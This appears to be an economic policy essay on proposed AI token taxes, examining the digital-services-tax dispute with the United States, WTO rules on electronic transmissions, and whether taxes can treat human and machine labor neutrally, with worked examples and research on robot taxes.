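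President Trump made his broadest threat on June 26, 2026. He said he would put a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, and that the tariff would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The EU had approved its trade deal with the United States the day before. It did not give in, according to Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026).

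Trump's legal power to do this quickly is doubtful. TaxProf Blog's *Herzfeld Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games* (2026) cites the Supreme Court's February ruling against his emergency tariffs as a sign that the court reads the president's tariff powers narrowly. According to Third World Network, a White House official said the new tariff would instead use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. That law requires an investigation that can take up to a year, so an immediate tariff seems unlikely for a country the government hasn't already investigated.

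The threat is still serious because the administration has been preparing to use that law. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in April that his office had drafted some possible actions on digital trade barriers (Hubacker, 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). In November the office ruled against 14 economies under Section 301, but over excess manufacturing capacity rather than digital taxes (USTR, 2026).

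The EU is now considering its own digital services tax. António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, included a 3% tax in his plan for the 2028–2034 budget. The technology lobby group CCIA urged the leaders to reject it (Stanciuc, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*, 2026). Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), citing Politico, describes the leaders as open to a fight with Trump over the tax. But their summit ended after midnight on November 27 without a budget deal (Rzeczpospolita, *„Polska będzie traktowana odrębnie, temat zamknięty”. Tusk po szczycie UE*, 2026). Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, supports an EU digital tax.

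An AI tax with a high revenue threshold could lead to the same dispute, since nearly all the companies above it would be American or Chinese. Cipollini (2025) argues that a digital services tax may break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on services even if it isn't based on nationality, because it falls mainly on foreign companies. He also points out that the United States has undermined the institution that would judge such a case. A country could reduce the risk by taxing all AI sellers alike, including its own, so France, for example, would tax Mistral on the same terms as OpenAI.

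### Customs duties on data

A government could also try to tax only foreign AI by charging a customs duty on it. For most of the time since 1998, WTO members had promised not to impose such duties on "electronic transmissions", which include downloaded software and films. At a meeting in Cameroon in March 2026, 164 members supported extending the ban through 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension, according to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026).

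The ban expired on March 30. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) calls this its first lapse, but the law firm Hogan Lovells' *MC14 a failure to reach consensus* says it also lapsed from 1999 to 2001. The WTO's General Council later met without deciding whether to restore the ban, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Smaller groups of countries have tried to fill the gap. In May, 19 countries agreed not to impose these duties, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2026). Their agreement applies only among the signatories, and it covers both a transmission and its content, according to the text quoted by Third World Network. A separate agreement among 67 WTO members also bans such duties, but the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have questioned its status within the organization, according to Trade β Blog's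 *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

None of this makes much difference to a tax on all AI sales to a country's residents, because the ban applied to customs duties, not to taxes like VAT that treat domestic and foreign sellers alike. Countries outside these agreements now have more freedom to tax only foreign tokens. But customs officers can't stop tokens at the border, so a country would need the same registration system and evidence of location that it needs for VAT. Hogan Lovells expects little immediate effect, partly because setting up such a system takes time.

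### What poorer countries would gain

Irwin and colleagues are right that a token tax would do more than a corporate tax for countries without AI companies of their own, but a VAT has the same advantage. Suppose Argentines spend $500 million a year on AI for personal use. A 10% token tax would raise $50 million if they didn't cut back. Argentina's existing 21% VAT would raise $105 million from the same purchases. Adding a token tax to the VAT would bring in more revenue, but so would a higher VAT rate on AI.

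Much of the money might also come from Argentines rather than from AI companies. If the companies pass on 80% of the token tax, Argentine customers pay $40 million of the $50 million. A poor country might still want the money for public services, but its gain from abroad would be much smaller than the total revenue.

EconoFact explains why some digital companies might bear more of a tax themselves. Suppose Facebook earns $3 billion from British advertisers at its most profitable price, and showing another advertisement costs it nothing. A 2% tax takes $60 million but doesn't change which price is most profitable, so Facebook has no reason to raise its price.

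AI is different because every token takes computing power. If a million tokens cost c to produce and the government takes a share t of the seller's revenue, the seller chooses its price as if its cost were

c / (1 − t).

When the production cost c is zero, the tax doesn't change the price. But if a million tokens cost $6 to produce, a 3% tax affects the price as much as raising that cost to about $6.19 would. AI customers will therefore probably pay a larger share of the tax than Facebook's advertisers do in the example.

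Even digital companies with very low costs seem to pass digital services taxes on to their customers. The Tax Foundation reports that Apple, Amazon and Google did so with Britain's 2% tax, and it cites research finding that European consumers bear most of the cost of such taxes. EconoFact considers the evidence inconclusive, partly because companies might raise or hold their prices at first to influence the political debate.

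The amount raised also depends on how much people can afford to spend. Many users in poorer countries rely on free versions, and a percentage tax on a free product raises nothing. A digital services tax can reach some of that use if the company sells advertisements aimed at those users. Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use, so Greece would collect no token tax from a company that replaced its clerks with American AI. Greek VAT would still apply to whatever the company sold to consumers in Greece.

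Nobody has a good estimate of how much poorer countries would gain overall. Irwin next plans to model a token tax and its alternatives for Britain, according to INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*. This work should help with the economics, but Britain has many more paying users than most of the countries his argument is meant to help.

### A coalition of the willing

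Irwin and colleagues recognize that the United States or China could use its power to block the tax, and they cite the American response to digital services taxes. They suggest that groups of willing countries adopt it together. Suppose a small country expects €50 million a year from an AI tax and exports €2 billion of goods to the United States. If a 100% tariff cut those exports in half, its companies would lose €1 billion of sales, 20 times the revenue from the tax. Even a small chance of that could make the government abandon the tax. A large group of countries could threaten tariffs of its own in response.

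Their evidence is that the EU passed its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. But a large enough majority of EU governments can pass laws of that kind over the objections of the others, while an EU-wide tax normally needs all 27 to agree. The Commission proposed a digital services tax in 2018, and the EU still doesn't have one. A smaller group of members can go ahead without the rest, but eleven countries that got permission in 2013 to introduce a joint tax on financial transactions still hadn't done it a decade later.

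Agreeing on what to tax could also take a long time. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called in 2024 for taxing AI across Europe but admitted he wasn't sure how to do it, according to Bloomberg Government.

A European coalition wouldn't protect Argentina or Cambodia unless they joined it or formed one of their own. For now, such countries would probably do better to make sure their VAT reaches foreign AI companies. Trump has complained about VAT too, but the tax is harder to call discriminatory when local companies pay the same rate. A country can also collect it without waiting for its neighbors.

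## Can human and machine labor be taxed alike?

Some people support a token tax mainly because they think the tax system unfairly favors machines. An employer owes payroll tax when it hires a clerk, but not when it buys tokens to do the clerk's work. Economists call a tax system neutral if it doesn't change choices like this one.

Leddy found neutrality to be a common theme in expert writing on AI taxes in August 2026, but the experts meant different things by it. The Tax Foundation wants the tax code to treat all business investment alike, including data centers. ITEP wants the code to treat buying AI more like hiring people.

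Even people who agree on comparing workers with machines may have different aims. Some want the same tax rate on both. Others want employers to choose between the two as they would without taxes. Still others want taxes on AI to raise what the replaced workers used to pay in tax. These aims call for very different tax rates.

### One job, several tax rates

Suppose a company pays an employee $60,000 a year. Payroll tax on her wage is 15.3%, or $9,180, split evenly between her and the company. She costs the company $64,590 and takes home $55,410 before income tax. Suppose also that a model can do her job with $6,000 of tokens a year.

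| Aim of the token tax | Rate | Tax on $6,000 of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raise some revenue, at Casar's rate on sales | 3% | $180 |
| Match the payroll tax rate | 15.3% | $918 |
| Leave the company's choice undistorted | 16.6% | $994 |
| Replace the lost payroll tax | 153% | $9,180 |
| Make the tokens cost as much as the employee | 976.5% | $58,590 |

The 16.6% comes from payroll tax, which makes the employee cost the company $64,590, or 16.6% more than the $55,410 she takes home. Suppose she would be willing to do the job for that take-home pay, and the tokens cost $60,000 instead of $6,000. Using the model is then wasteful, because the tokens cost more than the pay she would accept, but the company uses it anyway because employing her costs even more. A 16.6% tax on the tokens raises their cost to almost $70,000, so she keeps her job.

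At $6,000, however, the model would be cheaper than she is even without taxes, so a neutral tax system would let the company replace her. Only an enormous and far from neutral tax would change its decision.

To replace the lost revenue, a token tax needs a rate ten times the payroll tax rate, because the tokens cost a tenth of her wage. If their price fell to $600, the replacement rate would be 1,530%, while the rate that matches the payroll tax would still be 15.3%. These replacement rates assume that she never works again. If she finds a $40,000 job, she and her new employer would pay $6,120 in payroll tax, and a 51% tax on $6,000 of tokens would make up the difference. The Treasury may not need that token tax, since it would also collect about $12,300 a year in corporate tax on the company's extra profit.

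### Where the gap comes from

A company can deduct wages and tokens alike in the year it pays for them, so with a 21% corporate tax, a dollar of either costs it 79 cents. The gap comes mainly from payroll tax and the employee's own income tax, which nobody owes on a purchase of tokens. (Tokens aren't entirely free of such taxes, because the AI company's staff pay them on their wages.)

Deductions matter more when a company buys a machine. Wamhoff and colleagues compare a company that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years with one that spends the same amount on a machine, perhaps with a loan that it repays over ten years. The second company can deduct the whole $500,000 in the first year. At a 21% tax rate and 5% interest, getting the deduction early is worth about $20,000. But payroll tax on the employee's wages comes to about $62,000 on the same basis, three times as much. The advantage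 in this example comes from combining the early deduction with a loan. A company that pays cash for the machine deducts the money when it spends it, just as it does with wages.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) made the best-known estimate of the whole gap in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* For labor, they added the 15.3% payroll tax to an average income tax of about 10% for people below the top 5% of earners. They then adjusted for benefits such as health insurance, which the government doesn't tax but which they assumed workers value at 65 cents per dollar. This gave an effective tax of 25.5% on pay and benefits, or 33.5% after counting the public benefits people lose when they take a job.

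The estimate for equipment and software combines the corporate tax that companies actually pay with taxes on shareholders, lenders and owners of unincorporated businesses, then subtracts the value of deductions. If a machine returns 5% a year before tax and 4.5% after, its effective tax rate is 10%. The average rate was roughly 10% in the 2010s, down from about 20% in 2000, and faster deductions caused about half of the drop. The rate fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax law let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment at once. When a corporation borrows to buy equipment under that rule, the effective rate is roughly the lender's tax rate minus the corporate rate, which is slightly below zero by this estimate.

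Congress let the immediate deduction shrink starting in 2023, but the 2025 tax law restored it in full and made it permanent. This should have brought the rate on equipment back to about 5%, though nobody seems to have repeated the calculation. The widening gap may be mostly American. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) found that tax rates on labor and capital had stayed roughly constant in most of the European countries it studied over the previous decade.

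The American rates are hard to compare because the 25.5% is a share of everything an employer spends on a worker, while the 10% is a share of only the return on a machine. Suppose a company spends $100 on software that loses $23.40 of its value in a year, and its investors want a 4.36% return after tax. (Acemoglu and colleagues use both figures as averages.) The software has to earn $28.24 that year if the return is taxed at 10%, and $29.25, or 3.6% more, if it is taxed at 25.5%. So even if Congress raised the 10% rate to 25.5%, software would hardly become more expensive, and neither would AI chips, which also lose their value quickly. A token tax would have to be about 34%, minus any tax already included in the price, to raise the price of tokens by the same percentage as existing taxes raise the cost of labor.

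### Whether the gap causes too much automation

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that low taxes on capital lead companies to install machines that barely save them money. They call this "so-so automation." Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* uses self-checkout as an example. If the machines cost a store 2% less than its cashiers, the economy gains very little from them, but the cashiers lose their jobs.

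The model also assumes that a job is typically worth about 15% more to a worker than her next best option, based on the years of lower earnings that follow a layoff. This is a reason to tax labor less than capital. The best rates in the model are 18.22% on labor and 26.65% on capital, compared with the actual 25.5% and 10%. Moving to those rates would raise employment by about 4% and reduce the range of tasks that companies automate by about 4%.

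If Congress can't change those rates, the best option in the model is a separate automation tax of about 10%. A company would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10%. Employment would rise by 1.1% and output would fall by 0.1%. Unlike a flat tax on robots or tokens, this tax would apply only to tasks where people still have an advantage over machines. It wouldn't save the $60,000 job either, because replacing that employee cuts the cost by 91%.

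The tax would be very hard to administer. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Lawrence Katz doubts that a tax office could tell which tasks an investment affects, since one piece of software may help workers while another replaces them. He expects companies to relabel their equipment to get the lower rate. He also warns that automation that looks so-so at first can turn out to be important. Driverless trucks, for example, might save little on existing routes but eventually make it cheap to ship fresh food across the country, which would create other jobs.

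The ideal rates depend heavily on how much people would save and invest at different tax rates. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that investors respond about as strongly as workers do. The economist Robert Hall thought this was far too low, and suggested that if investors responded without limit, the best capital tax would be about 10%, the rate the United States already charged. According to Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), an earlier draft of the paper put the ideal rates at 9% for labor and 22% for capital. The finding that the tax code favors machines is more reliable than any of these numbers.

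The Tax Foundation objects that the argument leaves out the useful work cashiers could do once they no longer have to scan groceries. The objection is fair if they find such work quickly, but evidence on earnings after layoffs suggests that many displaced workers don't find equally good jobs.

### When a tax on automation is worthwhile

The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider argued in 2018 for tax neutrality between human and machine labor. As Irwin and colleagues summarize the argument, governments tax capital lightly to encourage innovation, but this stops being efficient when the capital does the work of labor. The remedies they discuss include an automation tax, an end to deductions for automation, and a higher corporate tax rate.

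A higher corporate tax rate wouldn't make the choice neutral. Replacing the $60,000 employee raises the company's profit by $58,590. The company keeps about $46,300 of that at a 21% tax rate and about $35,200 at 40%, so it replaces her either way. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proves more generally that a tax taking the same share of every profit leaves the most profitable choice unchanged, while a charge for each task a company automates can change it. A percentage tax on business tokens can also change the choice, because the company pays it only if it uses the model.

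Other economists see a tax on automation as a way to reduce inequality. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) divide workers into those whose routine jobs robots can take over and those whom robots make more productive. The government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, so if it gives generous support to low earners, some highly skilled people may cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two groups, so a skilled person would have to work longer to earn as much as a routine worker. This weakens the incentive to cut hours and lets the government give low earners more support.

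The tax is temporary in their model. People already in routine jobs can't change occupation, but young people can still choose one, and too much support for routine work would discourage them from learning anything else. In the December 2020 version, the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. It drops to zero once the older workers have retired. A government might find it hard to keep to this plan, because it could always help the remaining routine workers by taxing robots again.

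Rebelo and colleagues point out that their argument differs from Bill Gates's. In their model, automation makes the economy richer and raises total tax receipts, so the government doesn't need a robot tax to replace lost wage-tax revenue.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) needs fewer assumptions about how robots and people work together. Its formula relies mainly on estimates of how robots change wages at different income levels. One study Costinot and Werning used found that an extra robot for every 1,000 American workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. According to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), the published version puts the best tax at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The April 2022 manuscript put it at 3.78% to 6.42%. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

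The best rate may fall as robots spread, since each additional one may have less effect on wages. The rate also depends on how much the economy spends on the technology. Imports from China affected American wages about as much as robots did, but they were a much larger part of the economy, so the same method justified a tariff of only about 0.1%. Spending on AI is already much larger than spending on industrial robots. Unless AI also has a much larger effect on the pay gap, the method would give a lower tax for AI than for robots.

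Unlike robots, AI could narrow the pay gap if it mainly replaces well-paid programmers and lawyers. The reasoning behind these robot taxes would then favor no tax on AI, or even a subsidy. That conclusion could change if those people started competing for lower-paid work, as in the model by Growiec and colleagues, in which office workers move into manual jobs.

These papers give some support to a tax of a few percent on business AI, which is close to what Casar proposes. On $6,000 of tokens, the 5.1% rate comes to $306, so it would affect close decisions between a worker and AI, but not this one. Costinot and Werning find that taxing machines benefits society very little, even when income taxes are far from ideal.

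### What happened in South Korea

The closest thing to a real test of a robot tax is South Korea's cut to a tax break for automation. In August 2017, President Moon Jae-in's government announced a smaller tax deduction for companies that invest in automation (Yoon, *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, 2017). The change took effect in 2018. For large companies, the credit fell from 7% of the investment to 3% (ITIF, *Industries Impacted by Quasi Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations*, 2026).

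On a $100,000 robot, the credit would have fallen from $7,000 to $3,000, raising the after-tax cost by about 4%. ITIF reports that robot installations then fell by an average of 28% compared with the same industries in Japan. This is a surprisingly strong response to a small price change. Some companies may have bought robots early to get the larger credit, and other differences between the two countries may have contributed.

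The effect on jobs is less clear. Using industry and company data, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues found that affected companies increased employment. ITIF, which opposes robot taxes, appears to describe the same research but says the average effect was statistically insignificant. Both report that companies with enough money shifted from robots toward workers. Holtmann and colleagues also found that companies short of money cut investment overall. A tax on automation may therefore protect jobs at healthy companies but weaken struggling ones.

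Japan tried the opposite policy by giving companies a tax credit for equipment that raised productivity. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that eligible companies bought more robots. Companies that adopted robots didn't reduce their workforces right away, and their employment and sales rose over the next one to three years. Some of those jobs may have come from competitors without robots, so Japan as a whole may have gained fewer. But competitors can also be abroad, and Katz cites a study of France in which automation increased employment in industries that faced foreign competition, but not in others.

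If the Korean response is typical, even a small tax can have a large effect on how many machines companies buy, but it is much less certain that they will hire people instead. Token buyers might also respond differently from robot buyers, because a company that buys tokens can stop at any time and doesn't have to pay for years of work in advance.

### The exemption for business use

A neutral tax has to cover the tokens that businesses buy, which Irwin and colleagues exempt. Korinek and Lockwood exempt them too, but they don't claim that this would tax labor and AI equally. They would accept taxes on automated services that consumers buy, such as robotic delivery. Taxing a family's grocery delivery only when a robot makes it would offset some of the payroll tax on the wages of a person doing the same job. The tax wouldn't apply when a supermarket uses a model to plan its routes or order its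 stock.

The business exemption and the automation tax can both be right because they start from different assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that taxing automation is unnecessary once the government has set the right taxes on labor and capital. They recommend it only if labor taxes are too high and Congress can't or won't lower them. Someone who supports the exemption therefore has a good reason to support lower payroll taxes too.

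Of the token taxes proposed so far, Weinberg's comes closest to taxing human and machine labor alike. It applies to businesses, and its 10% rate roughly matches the employer's share of payroll taxes, but it doesn't account for the employee's share or her income tax. Casar's 3% rate is less than a fifth of the full payroll tax rate.

Cuban's per-token tax couldn't be neutral between human and machine labor at any fixed rate, because two companies could each spend $6,000 on tokens to replace the same kind of employee and owe very different amounts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price of $40 per million tokens, $6,000 buys 150 million tokens, and a tax of 50 cents per million comes to $75. At 12 cents per million, the average that agents paid on OpenRouter in November, the same money buys 50 billion tokens and the tax is $25,000.

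### Tokens that replace workers and tokens that help them

A different problem with a percentage tax is that it can discourage hiring, because companies also buy tokens to help their employees. Suppose a translation agency is thinking of hiring someone for $60,000 and giving her $6,000 worth of tokens. She would cost $70,590, including the employer's share of payroll tax, and the agency could sell her translations for $71,000, so it would hire her and make $410. A 15.3% token tax would add $918 to the cost, so the agency would lose money by hiring her and doesn't. The tax office then collects nothing on her tokens and loses the $9,180 in payroll tax on her salary.

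The 15.3% rate may still be close to neutral in a narrow sense. If taxes raise the prices of labor and tokens in the same proportion, their relative price stays the same whether the model helps people or replaces them. But the taxes make it more expensive to use labor and tokens together, which will disappoint anyone who supports the token tax to protect jobs.

A lower rate for tokens that help workers would bring back the question of why each company uses AI. Wamhoff and colleagues consider avoiding that question by listing the kinds of work that people could do and taxing companies that use machines to do them. This would treat new and old companies alike, but Congress would have to keep revising the list as people changed their minds about which jobs machines should do.

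Workers don't all face the same tax rate, either. Payroll tax takes 15.3% of a $60,000 salary but about 11% of a $300,000 one, because most of the tax doesn't apply to earnings above a cap. Income tax takes a larger share of the higher salary. A token tax that matched the taxes on a clerk wouldn't match the taxes on a lawyer, even if both used the same model.

The company may also have options besides an American employee and a model. Suppose a contractor abroad would do the $60,000 job for $6,500. Without a token tax, the company uses the model for $6,000. With a 15.3% tax, the model costs $6,918, so the company hires the contractor, who pays no American payroll tax. It could also go back to an older program that doesn't use tokens. To be neutral, Congress would have to tax each option in the right proportion, and a token tax covers only the model.

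A token tax rate can be neutral between human and machine labor for one kind of worker at one kind of company, but probably not for the economy as a whole. Congress could instead reduce the taxes and deductions that cause the two to be taxed differently.

### Changing payroll taxes and deductions

A payroll tax cut doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as AI. If Congress halved both the employer's and the employee's share, the $60,000 employee would cost $62,295 instead of $64,590. The translation agency would have more reason to hire, and a store choosing between cashiers and slightly cheaper machines might keep the cashiers. But the cut wouldn't save the job of the employee whom $6,000 of tokens can replace.

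Acemoglu and colleagues used their model to compare ways of spending the money the government gave up by cutting capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s.

| Tax change | Increase in employment | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cuts in capital taxes | 1.0% | $162,851 |
| Cut in labor taxes, such as payroll tax | 3.6% | $45,954 |
| Cut in capital taxes with an automation tax | 2.4% | $67,316 |

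The labor tax cut creates more than three times as many jobs for the same money, partly because it reduces automation instead of encouraging it. This result depends on the same disputed assumptions as the ideal tax rates. Workers already seem to bear most of the payroll tax, so a cut might eventually raise wages more than it lowered the cost of hiring. That would benefit workers but give employers less reason to keep them.

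The bigger obstacle is that halving payroll taxes, which pay for Social Security and Medicare, would cost about $900 billion a year, far more than a 3% tax on today's AI sales could raise. Katz suggests a cheaper alternative, subsidizing the wages of the workers most at risk from automation. The government would then have to predict which workers those are, and such forecasts may be less reliable for AI than for factory robots.

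Slower deductions would raise money. Congress could return to the rules in effect in 2017, or go further and adopt the gradual deductions Wamhoff and colleagues suggest. They think this would put AI on a "roughly neutral footing" with labor.

Slower deductions would raise the price of tokens only slightly. Suppose chips and other equipment account for half of the $6,000 that the company spends on tokens. If the AI company had to deduct the equipment's cost over five years instead of at once, then at 5% interest it would need to charge about $70 more, or a little over 1%. The economist Eric Zwick points out in his comment on Acemoglu and colleagues' paper that faster deductions change when a company pays its tax but not how much it deducts in total, so they are worth little when interest rates are low. He also cites studies in which employment stayed the same or rose where companies benefited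 more from such deductions, although one found that companies hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

Slower deductions would also apply to tractors, machine tools and everything else that companies buy to make their workers more productive. Limiting interest deductions would be more precise, because it would not affect companies that pay in cash.

Replacing part of the payroll tax with a VAT would do more. A VAT of about 4% could pay for halving the payroll tax if it covered all consumer spending and that spending didn't fall. It would apply to a company's products whether clerks or models did the work.

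But a VAT wouldn't remove the whole gap. The clerk's pay would buy about 4% less, so she might ask for a raise, and employers would then have a little more reason to automate. The government would still tax her work, though less than it does now, because wealth would bear part of the burden.
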